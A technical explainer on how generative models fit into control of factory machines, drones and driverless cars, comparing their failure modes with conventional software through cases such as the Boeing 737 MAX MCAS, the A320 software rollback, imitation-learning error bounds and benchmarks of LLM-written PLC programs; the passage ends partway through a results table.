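# Physical safety risks of generative AI in factory control, drone swarms and autonomous vehicles

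## Where do generative models sit in the control of a machine?

A generative model is a computer model that produces new text, program code, images or movements after training on large amounts of data. Most people know such models as chatbots, where a wrong answer only appears on a screen. Engineers now also connect them to factory machines, drones and cars, where a wrong answer can run a motor at the wrong speed, put two drones on the same course or steer a car towards an obstacle. Whether an error affects the machine's movement depends mostly on the model's place in the control system and on the software and hardware between its output and the motor.

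### The control loop

Automatic machines work by control loops. The US standards agency NIST describes the parts of a loop in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), which covers protecting the computers that run physical equipment. A sensor measures a physical property, such as temperature, and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares the value with a target, called the setpoint, and calculates a correction. An actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, carries out the correction. The sensor then measures the new state and sends it back to the controller, which engineers call feedback, and the cycle repeats. Feedback lets an oven recover after someone opens the door, instead of staying too cold as it would at fixed power.

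Much of industry calculates the correction by PID control (proportional, integral, derivative), which Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), in *When control meets large language models*, count among the most prevalent methods:

u(t) = Kp·e(t) + Ki·∫e(t)dt + Kd·de(t)/dt

Here e is the error, the setpoint minus the measurement, and u is the command to the actuator. The three terms respond to the present error, its accumulated past and its rate of change. An engineer chooses the gains Kp, Ki and Kd. Poor choices can make a machine respond sluggishly or oscillate around its target.

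### The layers of a plant, a drone and a car

The lowest level of a factory's control system is the programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that repeats a short cycle called the scan. AutomationDirect's *PLC Scan Fundamentals* explains that in each scan the PLC reads its inputs, runs its program and then updates its outputs. It misses anything that happens between two readings. In an example from AutomationDirect, which sells such equipment, a conveyor's position sensor emits over 2,000 pulses a second. An average PLC misses a few of them, and a diverter arm can then miss a box or crush it. Delay alone causes this failure, since the system contains no learned model.

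Feedback controllers for temperature, pressure or speed run in the PLC or in a plant-wide control system. In the supervisory layer above them, operators watch screens and change setpoints. Loops can also nest, so that one loop supplies the setpoint of another.

Other parts of a plant exist only to prevent harm. An interlock blocks an action while a dangerous condition holds. For example, it keeps a press from closing while the guard is open. A safety instrumented system handles emergency shutdown, according to LMU's *OT Security Notes* (2026). Engineers normally give this system its own sensors and logic, so that a fault in the ordinary controls does not also disable the shutdown.

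A drone has the same nested control on a smaller scale. PX4's *Controller Diagrams*, documentation for an open-source autopilot, shows a position controller that commands a velocity, a velocity controller that commands an acceleration, an attitude controller that turns the required tilt into a rotation rate, and a rate controller that acts on the motors. The autopilot caps several of these commands, so an extreme request from a higher level is reduced before it reaches the motors. The caps keep the drone within its flight limits but do not account for walls or other drones. Emergency shutdown has no simple equivalent in the air either, because a multicopter falls if its motors stop, so its fallback is to hover, land or fly home.

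In a car, a planner chooses a path based on a perception system's description of the road, and low-level controllers for steering, brakes and drive follow that path. The usual fallback is to stop, though a car stopped in a live lane is a hazard.

### Kinds of model

Engineers explicitly write the rules of conventional control software, such as interlocks, PID controllers and autopilots. A learned controller gets some or all of its behaviour from training on data. Many learned models are not generative. For example, a network that labels an image "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian" only picks from a fixed list.

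A large language model (LLM) is a generative model that takes in text and produces text, including program code and commands, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A vision-language model (VLM) also accepts images. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and words and outputs movements or a path to follow. A driverless car may contain several of these kinds of model, and operators seldom disclose which component failed in an accident.

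*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey of LLMs in control systems, lists three properties that separate an LLM from conventional supervisory software. An LLM can give different outputs for the same prompt, it generates numbers as tokens and therefore in discrete steps, and it can return a value that looks plausible but is wrong.

### Time scales

LLMs are too slow for some parts of machine control. For the fast end of the speed range, slides by Grob and Bresciani cover the control code of PX4, an open-source autopilot, and ArduPilot's *Copter Attitude Control* documents another. Siemens' *Interpretation of the measured variable "PN reaction time" via process image* works through the delay of a PLC whose program takes 10 milliseconds (ms) to run. For the slow end, *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (2026), a telecoms survey, gives reply times for models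 of 30 to 70 billion parameters on a single high-end graphics processor. *LMPVC and Policy Bank* (2025) reports timings for a local LLM that turns spoken commands into code for an industrial robot. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) had an LLM set the power of two small laboratory heaters, with rounds of checking before each command.

| Component | Typical time | Source |
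|---|---|---|
| Drone rotation-rate controller, PX4 default | 1.25 ms per update | Grob and Bresciani |
| Drone attitude control on a Pixhawk flight computer | 2.5 ms per update | ArduPilot |
| PLC with a 10 ms program, from input to output | 12 ms at best, 20 ms typically, 26 ms at worst | Siemens |
| LLM, one reply | 200 ms to several seconds | *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* |
| LLM writing robot code from one command | mostly under 1.5 s, just over 4 s at most when successful | *LMPVC and Policy Bank* |
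| LLM choosing heater power, with checks | 34 s on average, from 11 to 73 s | Vyas and Mercangöz |

These figures measure different things and can be compared only roughly, but the gap between them is large. The drone's attitude control updates 400 times in the second that an LLM might need for one short reply. Du and Chan consider millisecond control by an LLM infeasible and would limit the LLM to slow supervision of a fast conventional control loop.

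Slow processes tolerate the delay, but it still causes problems. In the heater experiment, the hardware kept running on the previous command while the LLM generated the next one. By the time the new command was ready, the heater temperatures no longer matched those in the prompt, and the mismatch led to more rounds of correction and even longer delays. The hardware run used GPT-3.5, which is several generations old. A newer model might need fewer rounds, but the temperatures would still change while it generated each command.

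The comparison is incomplete for driving. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, the company's own account of the software in its driverless cars, gives no cycle time for the planner. The cycle time matters because a car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres in a second.

### Writing the control program beforehand

An engineer can use a generative model at a desk, where its output moves nothing until someone loads it into a machine. A current example is PLC-GPT, a project of the University of Passau and the firm AKE Technologies. *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation* (2026), a paper from the project, describes plans to adapt an LLM to industrial automation through document retrieval and further training.

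The engineer's review, simulation, formal verification (a mathematical check that a program obeys stated rules) and trials on the machine can each stop an error here. *PLCWorld* (2026) simulates such a trial by running an LLM-written program scan by scan against a model plant, whose changing state supplies the next sensor readings. It scores task success and safety violations separately. Once the program is in service, the interlocks can still stop an error, unless the model also wrote them.

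Du and Chan rate this arrangement's guarantees as the strongest, because engineers can verify the whole program before it runs in the plant. That rating holds only if they do, and verification covers only the rules that someone thought to state.

An LLM can also propose the gains of a PID controller in this way. Nosrati and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight LLM, for gains that would give a simulated system a rise time under one second and an overshoot below 20%. In the simulation, which put no equipment at risk, the proposed gains met the rise-time requirement and produced an overshoot of roughly 20%.

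The protection is weaker when the code runs as soon as the model writes it. The voice-controlled robot in *LMPVC and Policy Bank* works this way, and a delay of a second or two leaves an engineer no time to read the program.

### Proposing commands and setpoints

An LLM can also work while the machine runs, choosing values that conventional software then carries out. *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (Hofmann, Piechulek et al., 2025) describes a voice interface of this kind for a machine that sprays a polymer coating onto bundles of wire. An operator speaks a request, for example to start the process with 20% more speed. Speech recognition turns it into text, and the LLM selects from three small conventional programs. One reads a value in the PLC, one overwrites it, and one adjusts it by an amount or a percentage. For this request the LLM calls the adjusting program with "application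 speed" and "20 percent", and that program calculates the new speed. The LLM then writes "Apply Coating" into a variable that the PLC monitors. The PLC matches those words to a fixed sequence and passes a job number to the robot arm's own controller, which steers the arm.

Hofmann and colleagues tested the idea on a separate demonstrator, a Siemens PLC with four adjustable values, using 50 commands and five models. A command counted as correct only if every value it affected came out right. Three versions of GPT-5 scored 96 to 98%, and two open-weight models scored 90%. Nine errors involved signs, mostly a dropped minus sign. For example, GPT-5 raised the speed by 10 when the command was to reduce it by 10. In three cases a model ran a program twice, and one of these raised the speed by 40 instead of 20. The coating machine runs a smaller model that was not among the five, so these percentages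 do not measure its reliability.

Each process value on the coating machine has a stored minimum and maximum, and the LLM can read both. Hofmann and colleagues do not say whether the PLC rejects values outside that range, so it is unclear whether the machine would catch a lost minus sign. They suggest human approval and safety levels as possible additions. Even a range check would accept a wrong value within the range, and a motor speed that is off by 20 units may well fall within it.

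Du and Chan express the general hope for this arrangement in a short piece of mathematics. Let θ be the value that the LLM supplies, θ* the ideal value and δ the error, so that θ = θ* + δ. Suppose that the fast controller's output changes by at most L times any change in θ. Then the error disturbs the command to the actuator by a limited amount:

‖Δκ‖ ≤ L·‖δ‖

where Δκ is the change in that command. A well-designed loop can absorb a limited disturbance, much as an autopilot absorbs a gust. Du and Chan call the resulting stability argument a design template and not a theorem, and it needs large errors to be rare.

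Even where the argument holds, it shows only that the loop is stable, which is not enough to make it safe. A stable loop can hold a motor steadily at the wrong speed. The inequality also doesn't help when the LLM chooses between named actions, because a wrong choice has no numerical size to limit. For example, the LLM might write "Apply Coating" when the operator asked it to wipe the nozzle.

Vyas and Mercangöz put checks between the generative model and the machine. In their heater experiment, one check tested whether a proposed command would bring the average temperature closer to its setpoint, and another tested whether the power was between 0 and 0.3 watts. Their general design hands control to a cautious fallback or a human operator if no proposal passes within a set number of attempts. The heater version instead applied the best command available when attempts ran out.

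### Interpreting sensor data

A model can affect what a machine does without issuing commands, by giving the controller information about its surroundings. Waymo's cars use two learned components for this. A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar (laser distance measurement) and radar data over time into a list of objects, their meaning, and embeddings, which are strings of numbers whose meaning is learned in training. A driving vision-language model (VLM), which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini model and then adapted to driving, handles rare scenes. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning ahead. The lane beside it may be clear, but the VLM can supply a signal that prompts the car to turn round or take another route.

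Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains why Waymo did not rely on the VLM alone, drawing on an interview with its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov. Models that reason token by token can take a long and unpredictable time to respond. Dolgov gave the example of an object appearing from behind a parked car, where "milliseconds really matter". These models also judge positions poorly and may overlook real objects or hallucinate others.

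Du and Chan rank interpretation as the easiest running-time role to certify, since it lies farthest from the fast loop. This ranking deserves some caution, because a controller that receives a false description of the road can follow all its rules and still hit something. Only a second source of information, such as another sensor, can expose the mistake.

### Producing the movement itself

Waymo's third component, the world decoder, uses the output of the encoder and the VLM to predict what other road users will do, produce maps and generate trajectories, the paths over time that the car could drive. Waymo calls the model that produces these trajectories generative. The full-size version is too large for a car, so Waymo uses it as a teacher to train smaller student models of the same structure, which run on board. This training process is called distillation.

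Waymo says a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" verifies the trajectories before the car follows them. It does not publish the layer's rules, say whether the layer is conventional software or partly learned, or explain what the car does after a trajectory is rejected. It is also unclear how independent the layer is. The world decoder produces both the trajectories and signals for validating them, so at least some of the information used in the check appears to come from the model being checked. If the encoder misses a pedestrian, the validation layer may miss that pedestrian too, unless it receives sensor data separately.

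Tesla and Wayve, a British developer of driving software, favour a single large network that turns camera input into a path, according to Understanding AI. They argue that simple designs improve most as models and data grow. Dolgov calls such a design "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale. His side argues that its own design is easier to test, because engineers who know which objects were in a scene can check the encoder's list against them, whereas a single network offers fewer points to inspect. Understanding AI suspects that both camps exaggerate the difference. It notes that Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system" but could find no details about it.

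Robots controlled by vision-language-action models (VLAs) have the same arrangement. Du and Chan's example is RT-2, which turns images and instructions directly into robot actions in under a second and has essentially no formal guarantees. They consider an external safety layer indispensable for such models, because without one a wrong movement would go straight to the low-level controller, which is designed to carry out the movements it receives.

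## How does a learned controller fail differently from conventional control software?

Conventional control software also causes accidents, mostly in four ways. Engineers may specify the wrong behaviour, so that a correctly written program does the wrong thing. A programmer may make a coding error, such as a reversed sign. A timing fault may make the program act too late or miss an event, as with the conveyor whose PLC misses sensor pulses. A broken sensor may feed false data to a program that cannot detect the error. Serious accidents often involve several of these problems.

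### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners crashed after a conventional control function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) repeatedly pushed the nose down, in each case because of one faulty sensor. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing all 157. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes the function and Boeing's assessment of it.

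The 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, and they tended to pitch the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) was high. MCAS countered this with a simple rule. If the pilots were flying by hand, the flaps were fully retracted and the measured angle exceeded a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. The pilots could stop or reverse this with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS repeated the command five seconds later if the measured angle was still high.

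On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor showed an angle about 20° higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds after the flaps retracted, and the crew trimmed it back up. Later, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few. On the Ethiopian flight, the left sensor read about 59° higher than the right one. That crew apparently switched off the electric trim, which stopped MCAS, but the aircraft was already out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the controls. About half a minute before impact, the electric trim was working again, and five seconds after the pilots used it, MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

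MCAS followed its rule each time, but the rule was weak because it accepted a high reading from one sensor even when the other disagreed. Indonesia's investigators, the KNKT, concluded that relying on a single sensor made MCAS vulnerable, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

Boeing had considered unwanted MCAS activation and rated it "major", two steps below "catastrophic", on the assumption that pilots would recognise the stabiliser's movement and counter it promptly. Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser directly, without simulating a faulty sensor. The NTSB points out that the test pilots therefore did not face the shaking control column and the conflicting speed and altitude warnings that a faulty sensor would also cause, all of which the accident crews faced together.

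People could still stop the failure, although they did not always understand it. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) describes the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, when another crew had the same fault. They cut off the electric trim and landed safely. The captain later reported the speed and altitude warnings, but not the stabiliser's movement or the use of the cut-off switches. The engineer who worked on the aircraft that night addressed a different problem.

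Because MCAS was conventional software, investigators of this accident could state the exact conditions under which it acted and match them to the flight recorder data. Boeing could then change the rule, and it developed an update with additional layers of protection. The accident also shows that a written specification does not guarantee safety.

### The Airbus A320 software rollback

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 pitched nose-down while cruising at 35,000 feet. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) reports that four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries. The movement lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to preliminary data from the French accident investigators (BEA, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*).

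A month later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. The ELAC, a computer that controls the elevators and ailerons, was vulnerable when it ran software version L104. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* reproduces the notice to airlines to replace L104 with version L103+. The measure affected about 6,000 aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025).

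A high-energy particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory, for example turning a 0 into a 1. Conventional software can guard against this. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, an engineer on a system-safety mailing list describes a system that stored three copies of critical data so that it could detect a corrupted copy and restore the value from another.

The rollback only partly matches the MCAS case. The Daniels article treats radiation as the suspected trigger, and the NTSB's investigation was still open when it appeared, so the incident is weak evidence for any particular coding error. It is better evidence that a new version of conventional software can weaken something that worked before, since EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation regulator, refers to a susceptibility "introduced by a software update". It also shows that identical software can expose thousands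 of machines at once. Both problems are often presented as unique to learned models.

### Examples in place of a specification

A conventional program starts from requirements that a tester can check one by one. If the requirement is that the motor stops when the guard opens, the tester opens the guard and watches the motor. Developers of a learned controller instead supply examples and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its average error on them:

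minimise (1/n)·Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input, such as an image, yᵢ is the desired output, f is the model and n is the number of examples. The formula defines good performance only on those n examples and doesn't specify the output for any other input. No document lists every image that should be classified as showing a pedestrian, so a tester can check only a sample.

Engineers can still set requirements for part of a learned controller's behaviour. They can require a car never to exceed a speed limit or a drone to stay below a certain height, and test those rules as they would for any program. Failures in the rest of the behaviour are harder to correct. When a model fails to detect a pedestrian, engineers usually can't trace the failure to a single wrong rule, as they could with MCAS, and every step of the calculation may have run exactly as the developers intended.

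Much of this comes from the task itself. Nobody has written a complete rule for recognising a pedestrian, and image software with hand-designed features performed worse than learned models. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) shows the error rate on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, falling from 26% with the older methods to below 3% with deep learning. For such tasks a learned model may be the safer choice, even though it lacks a full specification and is harder to verify.

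### Confident errors on unfamiliar input

A learned model produces an output for any input of the right format, including inputs unlike anything in its training data. Many image classifiers turn their internal scores z into probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The model's probabilities always add up to one across the labels it was trained to use. Suppose the labels are "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" and an unusual image produces scores of 2 and 8. The model gives "no pedestrian" a probability of 99.8%. That probability depends only on the gap between the two scores and does not show whether the image resembles the training data. The camera works, the program runs normally and no fault code appears, so a controller that switches to its fallback only after a fault code will keep operating as usual.

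The National Academies report describes a drone-racing controller that learned by trial and error and beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After a small change to the track, the human champions easily outperformed it because its training did not carry over to the new course. This controller was not a generative model, and the example involves worse performance, not an accident, but it shows that a small change in the surroundings can make a learned controller perform much worse.

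Conventional controllers can also fail outside the conditions they were designed for. An autopilot tuned for a light drone may oscillate when the drone carries a heavy load. But engineers can write a weight limit into the manual and check it with a sensor, whereas it is much harder to measure whether a track is too different from the ones a learned controller was trained on. Conventional software can also make silent errors, as MCAS did when it acted on a false angle reading without registering a fault. The difference is that a learned controller can make a silent error while every sensor works, and it will do so more often in a varied environment such as a city street than in a closed machine.

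### Hallucination

Generative models add another source of false information. An LLM learns to produce text that is likely to follow its input, and likely text may be untrue. If a tank's level reading is missing from the prompt, an LLM might write "62%" because similar numbers often appear in that position. A conventional program would more likely receive an error code or keep using the last value. The old value can also be wrong, but engineers know in advance that the program will use it and can limit how long it is used.

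Conventional software also makes false detections, but these usually start with a real but misleading signal, and an engineer can study how that signal arises. For example, a radar system may report an obstacle where a metal sign reflected its signal. A hallucination can occur without any such signal. An invented reading can have the right unit, a sensible value and the name of a real sensor, so it passes a check that looks only at format and range.

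### Varying answers and delays

An LLM calculates a probability for each possible next token and usually picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different commands. Developers can turn off this randomness, but small rounding differences between processors may still change which token is picked when two are almost equally likely, and every later token depends on that choice.

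Passing repeated tests is weaker evidence when the same input can produce different commands. If an LLM gives a wrong command in one run out of 100, it still has about a 90% chance of passing ten runs in a row (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). Conventional software can vary too, for example when two processes write to the same memory and the result depends on which finishes first. Engineers treat that as a defect to remove, whereas variation is part of an LLM's normal operation. A learned network that calculates a steering angle directly, without random choices, is as repeatable as most conventional programs.

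Delay also depends on the kind of model. A network of fixed size that runs once per sensor reading performs the same number of operations each time, so its delay is fairly steady. An LLM runs its whole network once for each token, and nobody knows beforehand how many tokens an answer will need. Repeated checks, as in the heater experiment, make the delay even less predictable. Developers can impose a time limit, but if it expires before the LLM finishes, the machine has no new command and needs a fallback.

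A conventional program can also miss its deadline, but engineers can usually work out the longest path through a short control program before using it. Many PLCs also have a watchdog, a timer that stops the program if one scan takes too long.

### Retraining and shared weights

*Generative AI Agents in Autonomous Machines* (Jabbour and Janapa Reddi, 2024) lists catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses an old ability while learning a new one, among the risks of generative models in machines. A model with a single weight w and output w·x shows the cause. Suppose that w = 1 and that the correct outputs are 1 for x = 1 and 2.5 for x = 2. The model gets the first right but outputs 2 for the second. Training on the second case alone raises w to 1.25, which corrects that output. Because both outputs depend on the same weight, the output for x = 1 also rises to 1.25 and is now wrong.

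Real networks have millions or billions of weights and can often fit both cases, especially if developers keep the old examples in the training data, but retraining does not guarantee this. An engineer who adds a rule to a conventional program can see which lines changed and which other parts use them, although the A320 rollback shows that this does not prevent every harmful side effect. Retraining can change every output, so testing only the corrected case gives little assurance about the rest.

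Machines with the same weights have the same weak points. If one car misjudges a certain road layout, the other cars in the fleet are likely to misjudge it too. Conventional software is also exposed to this kind of common-cause failure, as the 6,000 affected Airbus aircraft show. Identical software of either kind also has an advantage, because an operator can correct the whole fleet at once.

A backup controller that runs a copy of the same model protects against a broken computer but not against the model's own mistakes. If a controller gives a dangerous output for one input in 1,000, two controllers with independent errors would both fail on one input in a million. Two identical models that receive the same input and make no random choices would both fail on one in 1,000. Duplicate conventional programs have this problem too, but independence is harder to establish for learned models, because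 two different networks may have learned from similar data and have the same gaps.

### How small errors accumulate

Many learned controllers for robots and cars are trained to imitate an expert, often a human driver or operator. In the simplest version, behaviour cloning, the model learns to predict the expert's action in each situation. The weakness of this method appears once the model controls the machine, because each action affects what the sensors record next. If a car steers slightly too far left, its sensors record the road from a position the expert never occupied. The model has no examples from that position, so its next action is more likely to be wrong.

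*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives an upper bound on the resulting damage. T is the number of steps in the task, and e is the average probability per step that the model chooses a different action from the expert in situations that the expert reaches. Each step is scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is the worst outcome.

The bound follows in three steps:

1. Until its first mistake, the model is in the same situations as the expert. The probability that the first mistake happens at step t is therefore at most eₜ, the error rate at that step.
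2. After a mistake the model may be lost for the rest of the task. This costs at most 1 for each remaining step, and so at most T in total.
3. Adding up all steps gives extra cost ≤ Σ eₜ·T. Since the error rates eₜ add up to T·e, the extra cost is at most e·T².

With an error rate of one in 10,000 (e = 0.0001) and a task of 600 steps, which is one minute at ten decisions a second, the bound on the average number of bad steps per run is 0.0001 × 600² = 36. Most runs would still be perfect, because the chance of any mistake on the expert's path is at most 6%. The average would reach 36 if those 6% of runs went badly wrong, with all 600 steps bad.

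In practice, mistakes do not all come at the start. If they are spread evenly and the model never recovers, the average is about 18 mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction problem whose formula gives about 17 for the same numbers. Quadratic growth is therefore possible, but it is a worst case and does not predict how any particular machine will perform.

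Ross and colleagues also describe a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The model runs the task itself, the expert labels the situations it reaches with the correct actions, and the developers add these to the training data and retrain. After several rounds the data include the model's own mistakes and the way back from them. If the model then has an error rate e in situations that it reaches itself, the limit becomes:

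extra cost ≤ u·e·T

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. It is small when the car can recover within a few steps, for example after drifting 20 centimetres. With u = 1 the result is 0.0001 × 600 = 0.06, which is 600 times smaller than 36. With u = 10 it is 0.6. If one mistake can ruin the whole task, such as hitting a wall, u can approach T and the bound returns to 36.

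Several assumptions limit the use of these numbers:

- The two error rates are not the same quantity. The rate in the quadratic bound comes from the expert's situations and the rate in the linear bound from the model's own, where 0.0001 may be much harder to reach.
- The linear figure leaves out the cost of reaching that error rate. DAgger's full guarantee contains an additional constant, and the number of training rounds it needs grows with the length of the task.
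- A cost between 0 and 1 per step treats a collision as one bad step or a series of them. The bounds count deviations and say nothing about injuries.
- The expert has to label situations that the model caused. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in two video games, where a crash harms nobody. With a real car, developers need a simulator or a person ready to take over.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that with behaviour cloning, error can grow only linearly with the length of the task, even if the model never practises. The result requires a training loss based on the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the expert's action. It also requires a deterministic expert, the same policy at every step, and a model type that can represent the expert exactly. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make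 the imitation worse, once the total reward was put on the same scale.

For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, the worst case is more severe. The quadratic bound assumes that the model rarely departs from the expert's exact action, but a model almost never matches a steering angle exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the error can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the machine is stable and disturbances normally die out. Their proof uses two machines that look alike in the demonstrations but need different corrections. A smooth, deterministic model that copies the expert well will destabilise one of them.

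The same work also tested a generative model in a simulated system built to be difficult, where ordinary behaviour cloning accumulated large errors. The model, a diffusion policy, forms an action by gradually refining random noise. It did better than ordinary behaviour cloning, and improved again when it committed to four or eight actions at a time, a technique called action chunking. Sending no command at all still gave smaller errors in the long run than any of the learned policies, because this system settles by itself. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that behaviour cloning avoids the problem if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops both remedies, chunking and broader demonstrations. Chunking has a drawback in a changing environment, since a machine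 that carries out eight actions without checking its sensors cannot react to a person who steps in front of it after the second.

An imitation learner may get worse at correcting its course the further it strays from the demonstrations. Conventional systems also accumulate errors. For example, a drone that estimates its position only from its own acceleration drifts further off over time. But a PID controller applies the same formula wherever the machine ends up, and engineers can analyse whether it will return to its target.

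### Which failures are new?

The last column of the table is a judgement based on how the systems work, not on counts of accidents.

| Failure | Conventional software | Learned controller | Is it new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False sensor data | MCAS acted on one faulty sensor | Can act on the same false data | No |
| Specification | Written rules, which may be wrong | Examples, with rules for only part of the behaviour | Yes, in kind |
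| Unfamiliar conditions | Poor control outside a range that engineers can often state | Confident error with working sensors and no fault signal | No, but more frequent in varied surroundings |
| Invented information | False detections and outdated values | Hallucinated objects, readings or commands from generative models | Partly: false detections are old, invention without a signal is new |
| Varying output | A defect, for example in the order of processes | Normal in LLMs, avoidable in many other networks | No, but more frequent with LLMs |
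| Unpredictable delay | Missed deadlines, though engineers can often calculate the worst case | Large variation in LLMs, little in networks of fixed size | No, but more frequent with LLMs |
| Harmful update | A320 software version L104 | Retraining can change any output | No, but harder to confine |
| Common cause | Some 6,000 A320-family aircraft | All machines with the same weights | No |
| Accumulating error | Drift in a position estimate | Mistakes lead to situations without training examples | Partly: accumulation is old, this cause is new |

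## What goes wrong when a language model writes a factory machine's control program?

A program written by an LLM runs like conventional control software once an engineer loads it into a PLC. It reacts the same way every time and finishes each scan in milliseconds, so the LLM's varying answers and long delays no longer matter. But any mistake the LLM made is now one of the machine's fixed rules, like the weak rule in MCAS. Most research on the subject uses Structured Text, a common text-based programming language for PLCs.

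### A gripper that lifts too early

*PLCWorld* gives the example of a gripper that has to pick up a workpiece. The LLM's program commands the gripper to close, waits for a fixed time and then commands the lift to rise. The program has no syntax errors and its commands are in the right order, but the lift can rise even if the gripper hasn't closed.

In one of the benchmark's tasks, a gripper takes between 0.10 and 0.20 seconds to close and hold the part, and the PLC runs one scan every 10 ms. Suppose a program for this gripper waits 15 scans, or 0.15 seconds, before lifting. That is long enough if the gripper needs 0.12 seconds, but if it needs 0.20 seconds, the lift starts 0.05 seconds too early and leaves the part behind. On a real machine, a half-closed gripper might also lift the part and drop it, or the next station might start work on a part that isn't there. An engineer who tries the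 program a few times with a fast gripper won't see the fault.

A better program lifts only after a sensor confirms that the gripper holds the part, and stops with an alarm if confirmation does not come in time. A longer wait would be a weaker fix, because it would not help if the gripper jammed. An interlock on the lift could also prevent the accident, unless it relied on the same timer.

### Programs that compile but behave wrongly

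A compiler translates a program into instructions for the PLC and rejects it if the syntax or data types are wrong, but it has no information about what the machine should do. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave eight LLMs 301 programming tasks, ran each finished program beside a correct reference program with the same inputs, and compared the outputs after every scan. Each LLM wrote its programs directly and with three more elaborate methods. Of the 9,632 results, 84% compiled but only 72% produced the right outputs throughout.

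GPT-5.5 did better when it wrote programs directly; 97% of those programs compiled and 84% were correct. Across all eight models writing directly, 87% of programs were correct when the reference program had at most 20 lines, but only 49% were correct when it had more than 80.

GPT-4o made one of the errors when programming a shift register, a row of memory bits that all move one place at each step. A factory might use one to track which places on a conveyor hold a product. The program copied the new value into the first bit, then the first bit into the second, and so on, which filled the whole row with the new value. When a 0 entered a row of 1111, the result was 0000 instead of 0111. On the conveyor, the PLC would lose track of three products at once.

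These errors can be brief. Chen and colleagues examined 157 programs that compiled but behaved wrongly. In 98 of them, the outputs were correct again by the last scan of each test, so an engineer who checked only the end result would have missed the errors. A wrong output that lasts a scan or two may be harmless if it controls a lamp but dangerous if it controls a press, and the benchmark counts both as the same failure.

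*SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example based on a coking refinery. A controller had to use a setpoint of 500 when flow was low and 2,500 when the flow transmitter failed, even if flow was also low. One LLM-written program compiled but used 2,500 for both conditions. A test run with low flow exposed the error, and the LLM corrected it. Another program compiled but assigned the two values in the wrong order, so 500 would overwrite 2,500 if both conditions held. Both programs contain the right numbers, so a reviewer could easily overlook either mistake.

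### Results in a simulated plant

These tests used scripted inputs, whereas the simulated plant in *PLCWorld* responds to the program. Catching the gripper error requires that response, because the program's commands look correct until the simulation shows where the part is.

The benchmark has 100 tasks based on control relations found in industrial programs and engineering documents. Half concern motion control, such as positioning a table, and half concern material handling. Each program runs under several conditions, such as with a faster or slower gripper, which gives 473 cases. Four practitioners reviewed the tasks. Reference programs completed all 473 cases without breaking a safety rule.

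*PLCWorld* counts a task as successful if the plant reached the required state in time and in a permitted way. It counts a safety violation if the program broke a stated rule, for example by sending conflicting commands, ignoring an interlock or causing a prohibited movement.

Six LLMs each wrote three programs per task. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 83.96% of easy cases, which involve a single function, and Gemini 3.8 Flash completed every easy material-handling case without a violation. GPT-5.5 also succeeded in 84.09% of medium cases, which link several functions of one job, but its success rate fell to 24.51% on hard tasks, where independent jobs share equipment. In one hard task, assembly, inspection and rework share a turning table, and the program must withdraw every tool before the table moves.

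The violation rates in the table cover only programs that could run in the simulated plant.

| Model | Hard motion control: success | Hard motion control: violations | Hard material handling: success | Hard material handling: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.0% | 65.1% | 27.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.8% | 63.0% | 22.1% | 54.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.9% | 75.0% | 17.2% | 32.4% |
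| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 72.5% | 4.4% | 53.1% |
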